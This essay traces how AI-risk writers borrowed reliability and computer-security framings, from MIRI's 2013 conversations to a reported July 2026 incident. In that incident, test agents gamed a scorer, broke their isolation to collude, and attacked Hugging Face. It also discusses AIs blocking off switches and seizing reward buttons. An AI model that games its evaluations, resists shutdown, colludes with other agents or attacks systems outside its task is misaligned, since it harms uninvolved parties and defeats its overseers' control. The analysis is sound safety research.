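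Amodei asked whether this ruled out using a vision system that Google had built by statistical learning. Yudkowsky said that it didn't. He wanted the greatest rigour in the parts that choose the AI's actions and change its code, because an error there could permanently alter its purpose. A part that only supplied beliefs about the world could be less rigorous. If a proof checker accepted a proof, he didn't care what had produced it, unless it was a hostile superintelligence that could break out of its sandbox, the restricted environment in which it ran. He thought designers who began with a safe architecture could hold many parts to this lower standard, but he was much more pessimistic about adding the architecture afterwards.

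Steinhardt wasn't convinced that safety had to be built in from the start. He thought that the more technical work researchers did on safety, the later they could add it. Starting with it would take the least technical work, in his view, but far more effort to persuade the people building AI.

Yudkowsky and Steinhardt also disagreed about testing. Yudkowsky trusted a statistical guarantee only for what it covered. He accepted that if 1,000 items drawn from a well-mixed barrel are all good, the next has less than a one in 1,000 chance of being bad. But 10,000 trials in a simulation and one in the real world are not draws from the same barrel. He thought becoming superintelligent would change many conditions that nobody could vary beforehand. Steinhardt replied that the world changes all the time, so an AI that couldn't cope with change would fail long before it became superintelligent.

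Yudkowsky answered that an AI can notice a false belief because its predictions come out wrong, but has no such check on its goals. If a fault changed 10% of them, nothing would alert the AI to the error, even with the other 90% intact. This is a good reason not to expect an AI to repair its own goals, though it doesn't rule out testers detecting the fault from outside.

### The robot on its way to Mars

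Muehlhauser made the spacecraft comparison during this argument. He said engineers sending a robot to Mars test some parts statistically, prove properties of others and add spare hardware in case of cosmic rays, because failure is expensive. He argued that Friendly AI deserved more of this effort because failure would be much worse. Yudkowsky said that Mars probes and space shuttle software might be useful "intuition pumps" for people who didn't know how much work goes into verifying such systems. He considered AI harder, since a probe doesn't rewrite itself or become superintelligent.

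The comparison with spacecraft is a reliability analogy, because spacecraft are mostly lost to faults and mistakes. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after one program supplied figures in imperial units and another read them as metric. Four of the Shuttle's computers ran the same flight software, so its designers guarded against a shared error by giving a fifth computer a backup program that a separate team had written.

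Steinhardt objected that the Mars rover's engineers could take advantage of a very restricted environment. "Space is really nice, because there's not that much stuff," he said. Muehlhauser agreed, and concluded that AI would need even more work. Steinhardt thought it would also need a different kind of work, with less reliance on formal proof. Muehlhauser pointed out that the rover's engineers hadn't relied on proof alone either.

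Spacecraft are also a weaker example of the one-chance requirement than they seem. In 1997 the computer on Mars Pathfinder kept restarting after the landing. Engineers reproduced the fault using a copy on Earth and sent the probe a fix. This worked because the probe still accepted instructions, whereas Yudkowsky feared an AI that would resist them.

The comparison to spacecraft software was made in a private meeting in 2013 and became public on 13 January 2014, when MIRI published a summary of the conversation with a link to the transcript (MIRI 2014). It was a passing illustration, and Yudkowsky quickly said how it fell short. MIRI's later post on safety engineering uses a Mars rover differently, as an example of a machine that is hard to verify because nobody on Earth can steer it directly.

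### A hand over the button

The conversation moved from accidents to something more like an attack when Karnofsky and Amodei defended AIs that only advise people. Yudkowsky imagined asking one for a plan for a protein-making facility to cure malaria. The plan would work, but it would also contain the beginnings of another AI, labeled "malaria curing efficiency modulator", with an explanation too hard for anyone to follow. Amodei replied that the builders could ask the AI to display what it expected to happen, and reject the plan if the forecasts showed something alarming. Muehlhauser answered that they would then be trying to outsmart a superintelligence and make sure it wasn't subtly tricking them. In Bur's example the AI also gives a harmful answer that meets the stated goal, but here Muehlhauser compares checking the answer to a contest.

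Yudkowsky and Steinhardt disagreed in the same way about an off switch. Yudkowsky wanted a design for an AI that pursues goals, changes its own code and still lets people shut it down. Steinhardt suggested a program that regularly reads an input of 0 or 1 and must stop when it reads a 1. He was certain that specialists in program verification had solved minor variations of this problem. Yudkowsky found the solution uninteresting because an AI whose goal was to stack red blocks as high as possible could obey the rule and still put its hand between the programmer and the button, so that the 1 never arrived.

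Steinhardt's program deals with accidental failures of a switch. Yudkowsky's AI defeats the switch deliberately, much as a burglar might cut the wire to a working alarm. It does so because being switched off would leave it with a shorter stack, and it need not dislike the programmer. Steinhardt agreed that the AI would block the button. He thought this harder problem was important, but that researchers would first have to work out how an AI should represent itself as part of its surroundings.

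### Who attacks their own ideas

Yudkowsky also repeated the complaint from Muehlhauser's July post that people in computer security and cryptography invent an algorithm and then try to break it, as Schneier would, but hardly anyone did this with ideas for Friendly AI. For instance, he said, people didn't look at AIXI, the mathematical model of a perfect reasoner, and notice that it would kill its user to hold down its own reward button. He had found the flaw in each of about ten of his own ideas before arriving at *Creating Friendly AI*, which he now called "crap" too.

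The critics didn't accept that this skill was rare. Karnofsky said criticising one's own work was standard practice, and that people did it badly for Friendly AI because they didn't take the subject seriously. He added that a field can have the skill even when individuals lack it. Steinhardt said his adviser had the skill and yelled at him for not criticising his own ideas enough. Amodei asked for examples from outside Friendly AI, because all of Yudkowsky's evidence came from a subject whose importance was disputed.

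Later in the conversation, Yudkowsky explained his own habit differently. He said it came more from assuming the problem was very hard, and so not believing his early ideas could be solutions, than from self-criticism. An engineer could share that attitude without ever having thought about attackers.

According to notes published by MIRI (2014), Steinhardt told Muehlhauser on 21 January 2014 that he would persuade other researchers by pointing to bad outcomes from poorly engineered systems and to people's growing reliance on autonomous ones. Muehlhauser said he had once written a draft along those lines, called "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but that some people weren't excited about presenting the problem that way.

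## Which comparison dominated, and whether one justifies the other

Most writers on AI risk between 2001 and 2013 expected a powerful AI to do harm because its builders had made a mistake, which is also how reliability engineers usually think about failure. They differed more about what the AI would do next. In some texts it keeps doing the wrong thing, like a machine with a faulty setting, while in others it deceives and resists people, like an intruder. Yudkowsky's main text from between *Creating Friendly AI* and his 2006 chapter is a useful test because it describes the same danger without borrowing from reliability or security engineering.

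### A goal for the AI, and an off switch

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a Friendly AI should work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be, and should act on those wishes where they agree. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly guesses that it contains the diamond, which is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his instruction without getting him what he wants.

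The essay mentions a Boeing 747 and a toaster oven only to show that it is easier to explain why somebody wants to fly to London, or wants toast, than to explain the machine. Yudkowsky names no engineering or security practice as a model, but some of his precautions would look familiar to a reliability engineer. If people's wishes turn out to be too chaotic to predict, the young AI calls a programmer, suspends itself or carries out a controlled shutdown rather than guessing. He also warns that parts people trust separately may not be trustworthy together, as the makers of Ariane 5 had learned when they reused software from Ariane 4.

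He asks for less perfection here than he did two years later. The programmers must try their best to define how the AI should work out people's wishes, "but they do not need to be perfect", because the AI can find out which definition people would prefer and replace the original with it. This narrows the one-chance requirement but doesn't remove it, because the first definition still has to be good enough to start the process, and the AI has to keep its goal intact while it rewrites itself.

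Before setting the AI irrevocably in motion, the programmers might let a "Last Judge" look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. Yudkowsky would let the programmers switch the AI off but not steer it. He would allow them about three attempts, which he counts as 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no choice). He distrusts longer searches, partly because programmers who kept looking could end up with a future that suited only themselves.

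Human attackers hardly worried him. When people sometimes asked what would happen if al-Qaeda wrote an AI, he answered that it would cover the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an, just as a well-meaning team's AI might cover it with smiley faces. He thought malice would make almost no difference to the result, since both groups would make the same technical mistakes. He planned to worry about terrorists after he had finished worrying about brilliant, well-intentioned researchers with millions of dollars in venture capital, who were far more likely to build an AI first.

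### The texts side by side

| Text | Comparison with a named practice | Cause of failure | What would count as safe enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) | none | a wrong goal or a misunderstood program | a satisfactory first design and an off switch |
| Yudkowsky's chapter on global risk (2006) | bridges and chips; computer intrusion in passing | builders who think they understand the AI too early | a design that would stay friendly even with absolute power |
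| *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) | none | builders' ignorance | positive knowledge that the next step is safe |
| The institute's summary (2010) | none | one bad change among a million | strong guarantees about the AI's motives |
| Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) | reactors and power plant software; information security for a luggage scanner | situations nobody foresaw; human smugglers | knowledge of what the AI is trying to do |
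| Yampolskiy's conference paper (2011) | safety engineering | bugs and hardware faults | a proof of safety for every generation |
| Yampolskiy and Fox (2012) | verification and reliability; confinement | wrong goals, random faults, an AI that escapes | proof, and an AI that wants to cooperate |
| Muehlhauser on the security mindset (July 2013) | computer security | a goal with an unwanted solution | a result that survives attempts to break it |
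| Muehlhauser on transparency (August 2013) | safety-critical software | flaws that testers can't see | testing, plus insight into how the system works |
| Muehlhauser on proofs (October 2013) | cryptography; chips in a footnote | gaps in the specification or the proof | a proof and tests, but never certainty |
| MIRI's strategy conversation (October 2013) | autopilots and Mars robots; cryptographers' habits | a corrupted goal, or an AI that defends its goal | great rigour wherever the AI chooses actions or changes its code |
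| Muehlhauser and Bostrom (December 2013) | none | goals that people don't share | goals that include human welfare |

The second column counts only explicit comparisons with a named practice, which excludes Yudkowsky's landmine and Muehlhauser and Bostrom's aliens. The table leaves out *Creating Friendly AI*, a whole book that is too long to count as one text alongside a short blog post. Of the twelve texts in the table, reliability comparisons dominate in four: the 2006 chapter, Bostrom and Yudkowsky's treatment of general AI, Yampolskiy's conference paper and Muehlhauser's post on transparency. Security comparisons dominate in two, both by Muehlhauser. Two texts use both kinds about equally, and four use neither.

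This grouping is a matter of interpretation, and another reader might add the 2010 summary to the reliability group because it discusses chips, although the chip there is the machine an AI runs on rather than a model for building one. The chronology is clearer than the totals. No text in the table from before July 2013 leads with security. The security mindset became an explicit label only in Muehlhauser's post, but Yudkowsky had already used the reasoning in 2006, when he wrote that a system isn't secure if it searches for ways to defeat its own security.

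Two well-known works outside the table look like exceptions. Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) describes a chess-playing robot that would resist being switched off and would break into other machines, but he derives this behavior from the robot's goal, not from a comparison with hackers. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) cites him for the point that more resources help with nearly every goal, so an AI could seek them without any human lust for power.

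Ray Kurzweil used a security comparison in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) to reassure people. Defences against computer viruses had kept up with the viruses, and this gave him some comfort about more dangerous self-replicating technologies.

The causes column leans further towards reliability than the comparisons column. Nearly everything in it starts with something the builders got wrong or failed to foresee, except for the smugglers and the people who attacked cryptographers' systems.

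None of the twelve texts sets a numerical safety standard for AI like those used in reliability or security engineering. Reliability engineers usually work to a failure rate. Aviation regulators, for instance, want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Security engineers more often estimate how much time and money an attack would take. The writers of the twelve texts wanted a proof of safety, or knowledge of the AI's aims, because they thought there might be no chance to recover from a single failure.

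### From the worst case to an enemy

Engineers often design for a worst case they don't expect to meet. Yudkowsky did so in 2006 when he told designers to assume the AI would have absolute power. This differs from assuming that the AI is an enemy, which would act to bring the worst case about, though a writer can easily slide from the first assumption into the second.

A small calculation shows what the slide leaves out. Suppose a design has a flaw that chance triggers once in 10,000 uses, at a cost of £1,000. Another design has no such flaw but costs £1 more per use. If only chance matters, the flaw costs 10p per use on average, and the cheaper design is the better choice. Now let q be the probability that somebody triggers the flaw on purpose. The average loss per use becomes

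(1 − q) × £0.10 + q × £1,000

This exceeds £1 once q is above about 0.0009, or one in 1,100. The designer needs some reason to put q above that figure, but doesn't have to be sure that an enemy exists. If the possible loss is human extinction, a much smaller q would be enough, and the argument then depends heavily on a number that nobody knows how to estimate.

Yudkowsky told designers to assume the AI had absolute power as a test of the design, so he didn't need such an estimate and gave none. He and other contributors later called this the Omni Test on an Arbital page last updated in 2017. It checks whether an AI would hurt people if it knew everything and could do anything. If it would, the programmers have written a program that looks for ways to do harm, and they shouldn't rely on it failing to find any.

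They compare this with the way NASA treats software. Engineers who discovered that a space probe's operating system would crash if seven planets lined up would fix the fault even though they didn't expect that to happen, because the crash would show that something was wrong with the program. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, treat every crash as a security flaw because one of its many attackers on the internet might be able to exploit it. NASA follows nearly the same rule even though it has no enemy in space, so a writer can borrow the rule without claiming that the AI will be an enemy.

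The missing premise matters when somebody argues that the worst case is likely. The commenter on Joshua Fox's post who expected a superhuman AI to defeat every layer of protection at once assumed that the AI would have the greatest ability imaginable, and gave no reason why it would.

A commenter on the Arbital page raised a different objection. Advice to adopt the security mindset usually assumes that extra work is a small burden compared with the damage from a successful attack. The commenter thought AI researchers had to choose between working on problems that would almost certainly make a proposal fail, such as making an AI a hundred times as expensive to run, and working on subtler problems that a security expert would notice. Time spent on one kind left less for the other, and neglecting either could lead to failure. The commenter preferred to find some workable approaches first and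 become more suspicious later, and guessed that this would also have been the right order in the early days of cryptography.

This is a good objection to treating every theoretical flaw as urgent. But early cryptographers could replace a broken cipher, even if its users had already lost some secrets. Working in the same order is much riskier if the one-chance requirement holds. The commenter knew this, and found the usual arguments for the requirement quite implausible, especially the expectation that an AI would progress very fast. Their disagreement with MIRI was therefore more about the speed of AI progress than about computer security.

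### From search to attack

The contributors to Arbital also explain in logical terms why security is harder than ordinary engineering. A bridge builder has to find one design that stands up. A security engineer has to find one design that survives every attack the opponent can think of:

- ordinary engineering: there is a design d such that d works
- security: there is a design d such that, for every attack a, d survives a

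The contrast is a little too simple, because a bridge also has to survive every lorry within its weight limit. But the builder can cover them all with one calculation for the heaviest. No single worst attack covers all the others, so each new kind of attack may need its own argument.

An AI that searches for high-scoring actions puts its designers in the second position. Their definition of the goal has to give the right answer for every action the AI might consider, and an error on one option out of 100,000 can decide the outcome. This follows from search alone, but an argument that the AI would attack needs two further premises. The AI's options must include acting against people or their safeguards, and doing so must help it score higher.

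At a Singularity Summit, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an AI rewarded for compressing its sensory data better would do science and make art, because both reveal patterns. But the AI could earn far more reward by building devices that encrypt long strings of zeros and then reveal the key. The encrypted strings look random and can't be compressed until the AI has the key, which lets it compress them to almost nothing. The design would have failed badly, but the failure itself involves no attack on anyone.

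The other example is AIXI, the model reasoner that Yudkowsky expected to seize its own reward button. Its inventor, Marcus Hutter, had imagined that people would control the reward to train AIXI to do useful work, but his student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by taking control itself. Arbital adds that this would not be a malfunction, because AIXI would be doing exactly what its definition says. The search is the same kind as in Schmidhuber's case, and it leads to an attack only because people control something that affects the score.

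Muehlhauser's July 2013 post doesn't supply these premises in general. In Bur's example, the AI harms a patient through a written answer but has no reason to fight anybody. Yudkowsky supplied the premises for one case in October, when he imagined an AI that blocks its off switch to stack more red blocks. Muehlhauser and Bostrom supplied a general version in December, arguing that nearly any goal requires resources and that people would try to stop an AI from taking theirs. The premises are plausible for an AI with a wide choice of actions and a goal it can always pursue further, but much less so for a program that chooses only among bridge designs.

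In a later online discussion, one participant claimed that the security mindset was enough to show that most powerful AIs would wreck what people value. Another answered that the reasons to adopt the mindset are claims it can't prove: people have trouble writing complete instructions, harmful actions would help with most goals, a slightly wrong goal gets worse under strong optimisation, and an AI can understand what people want without caring about it. Even very suspicious people don't worry that hackers will read passwords directly from their minds, because nothing suggests that hackers can. This seems right. Looking for attacks helps people find weaknesses once they have a reason to expect an attacker, but it doesn't give them that reason.

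### From human attackers to AI attackers

Other writers began with human criminals or spies and put an AI in their place. Yampolskiy and Fox did this when they hoped that methods for identifying malicious software would develop into methods for identifying a disguised superintelligence. Bostrom and Yudkowsky did not do this with their luggage scanner, because they discussed smugglers and general AI separately.

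Human attackers have motives such as money or secrets, but a writer who compares an AI to an attacker has to explain what its motive would be. Yampolskiy and Fox argued that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would use up the resources people need to survive. They didn't show that defenders would be able to learn from one attack before the next. Kurzweil's optimism about computer viruses depended on defenders having that chance, because a virus that wipes some computers leaves people alive to improve their defences.

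The usual measure of success changes too. Security against people often works by making an attack expensive. Arbital describes an ideal case in which a government finds it cheaper to send a burglar to someone's flat than to read his files over the internet. Schneier distinguished cryptography that stops your kid sister from cryptography that stops major governments. Arbital adds a third category, security that stops superintelligences from getting what they want, and calls it unobtainable.

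They support this with an imaginary password system. Its builder has put the machine in a fortress and proved that the program will never act without the right password. But suppose the program compares a guess with the password one letter at a time and stops at the first wrong letter. A guess with the right first letter then takes very slightly longer to fail. If the password has 20 random lower-case letters, somebody who has to guess all of it faces

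26²⁰ ≈ 2 × 10²⁸

possibilities. Somebody who can measure the delays can find each letter in turn, with at most 26 guesses, and so needs no more than 20 × 26 = 520. Repeating every guess a million times to average out random delays would still take only 520 million attempts. As with Rabin's cipher, the proof is correct and the attacker goes round it.

The example shows that a defender can strengthen the wrong part of a system. It gives less support to the claim that nobody could ever secure a system against a superintelligence, because human experts can find this flaw and know how to remove it by making every refusal take the same time. The argument for the stronger claim compares people facing a superintelligence to mice facing humans, which assumes a very large gap in ability. A second argument is that an AI able to communicate with people could manipulate them, because human brains are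 complicated systems with no security guarantees. This argument is better, since engineers can't fix the weaknesses of a human operator as they can fix a flaw in software.

If they are right, the comparison with security implies that builders shouldn't rely on security. Arbital accepts this. It recommends that the first line of defence be an AI that doesn't want to hurt people, with barriers only as a precaution in case that fails. It argues that designing such an AI resembles designing a cipher, because both require people to imagine clever options they would rather not think about. But an AI designer who succeeds has no enemy, whereas a cryptographer expects enemies however good the cipher is.

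### Whether training thinks back

The AI researcher Quintin Pope disputed the security comparison in 2023, when companies were building their most capable systems by training large neural networks. He argued that intuitions from computer security are poor guides to teaching an AI good values, because there is usually no hostile intelligence looking for holes in the training method, and the mathematical principles that govern training don't "think back". He agreed that a badly trained AI might think back, and that people would then need a security mindset. But he thought the research problem was how to avoid producing such an AI, and he saw enormous progress on it. He cited a study in which the language model RoBERTa learned shortcuts from a small set of examples when it had little prior training on general text, but learned the grammatical rule the examples were meant to teach when it had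 much more.

A commenter replied that even if training is neutral, it is still a search through possible programs for one that scores well on the data and scoring rule its designers chose. Before running it, the designers need to ask whether they really want whatever program scores best, because that program may reason about them in turn. The commenter believed that a well-behaved AI was a narrow target that most scoring rules would miss, so choosing a rule already called for a security mindset.

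Pope is right that there is no attacker during training, which makes it harder to argue directly from cryptography to machine learning. But even without an attacker, we can't assume, as a reliability engineer might, that flaws matter only as often as chance triggers them. A strong search can turn a rare error in the scoring rule into a common result. Whether it does depends on how many high-scoring programs are bad and whether the training method tends to find them. The RoBERTa result is evidence that more training can make the intended rule easier to find, at least in grammar. It can't show what happens with goals, where a program might behave well during training for the wrong reason. Neither Pope nor the commenter estimated how often this would happen.

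### Probes and reactors again

Yudkowsky never gave up reliability comparisons. In 2025 he and Nate Soares compared superintelligence to space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security in "A Cursed Problem", Chapter 10 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The companion page, *Resources for Chapter 10*, says the chapter covers what makes an engineering problem hard and the hard problems people have faced before. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, explains in his review of the book that engineers can only approximate the conditions of a Mars landing before the craft arrives. He summarizes the book as claiming that controlling a superintelligence would be like the hardest space missions, only harder.

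The three comparisons make separate points, so none has to justify another. A space probe shows why builders may be unable to repair a machine after launch, a reactor shows how a process can outrun its operators, and computer security shows why a rare flaw may not stay rare. Each comparison needs its own argument that AI has the feature in question. For example, an AI could search very well but improve slowly enough for people to correct it. The comparison with computer security would then hold, but the one with the reactor would not.

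Yudkowsky used a Mars example again in a post that PulseAugur, a news aggregator, lists as "Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI" (artificial superintelligence). The post opens with Viking 1, one of two landers in a programme that cost about a billion dollars in the 1970s. The lander worked on Mars for six years. In November 1982, controllers sent it new instructions for charging its batteries and accidentally overwrote the data it used to point its antenna at Earth. They never regained contact.

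The loss of Viking 1 illustrates the one-chance requirement better than a crash landing does. People had been able to correct the lander for years, until one bad correction ended that. An AI that rewrites itself could likewise stop accepting corrections because of a mistake, without any plan to escape. The comparison belongs to Murphy's side of Schneier's contrast, as Yudkowsky acknowledges in his title.

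### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, something like the passage from search to attack happened on a large scale. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, on a set of cybersecurity problems. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two investigators from METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that many of the agents had tasks that an unintended fault in the test made impossible. These agents looked for another way to get a passing score.

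They soon knew how to produce the expected answers, so most had little reason to steal them. But they believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got the answers, and the attack grew out of their attempts to learn how it worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary published the day after the report, listed several motives from the agents' written reasoning. The most common was learning about the scorer, though some agents wanted solutions to particular tasks or access to shared resources.

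As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never put in place the check the agents feared. The agents attacked a company that had nothing to do with their tasks, partly because they were wrong about how their test worked.

None of this required hostility towards Hugging Face. Greenblatt writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although they worked hard to deceive the scorer. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the other agents. Their motives made little practical difference to Hugging Face, which needed the defences a security engineer would recommend against criminals because its opponents were intelligent, looked for weaknesses and followed up the ones they found. OpenAI's trouble began with broken test questions and agents that kept looking for a way to pass, which are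 closer to the failures a reliability engineer would investigate.

In this case, unlike the bridge-design example, the agents could act against other people's safeguards, and doing so looked useful to them. But the conditions were unusually favourable to this behaviour, because the testers had asked the agents to break into software, so attacking something was already the obvious way to get a result. An AI that plans delivery routes might never consider it. The investigators also didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour.

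Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest, which doesn't quite fit the picture of an optimiser that cares only about its own score, either. Wijk and colleagues attribute this partly to a general inclination to help "peers". That inclination also undermines any attempt to judge the danger one agent at a time. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Of 533 that had been in contact for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined it. In terms of Littlewood and Strigini's equation, their failures had become highly correlated. Testers who ran a single isolated agent thousands of times would have missed this, because some of the experiments needed a group.

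The evidence about motives, which comes mainly from the agents' written reasoning, has its own weakness because the investigators relied on another AI, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of that reasoning. The same model had taken part in the attack, though Greenblatt puts its share of the activity at roughly 5%. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes the investigators as saying they saw no cases of the model lying in its analysis but weren't confident they would have caught it.

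According to Mother Jones, Cotra wrote afterwards that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover and that she wasn't sure people would get another warning before it was too late. The incident doesn't establish the one-chance requirement, because Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and people were able to study what had gone wrong.
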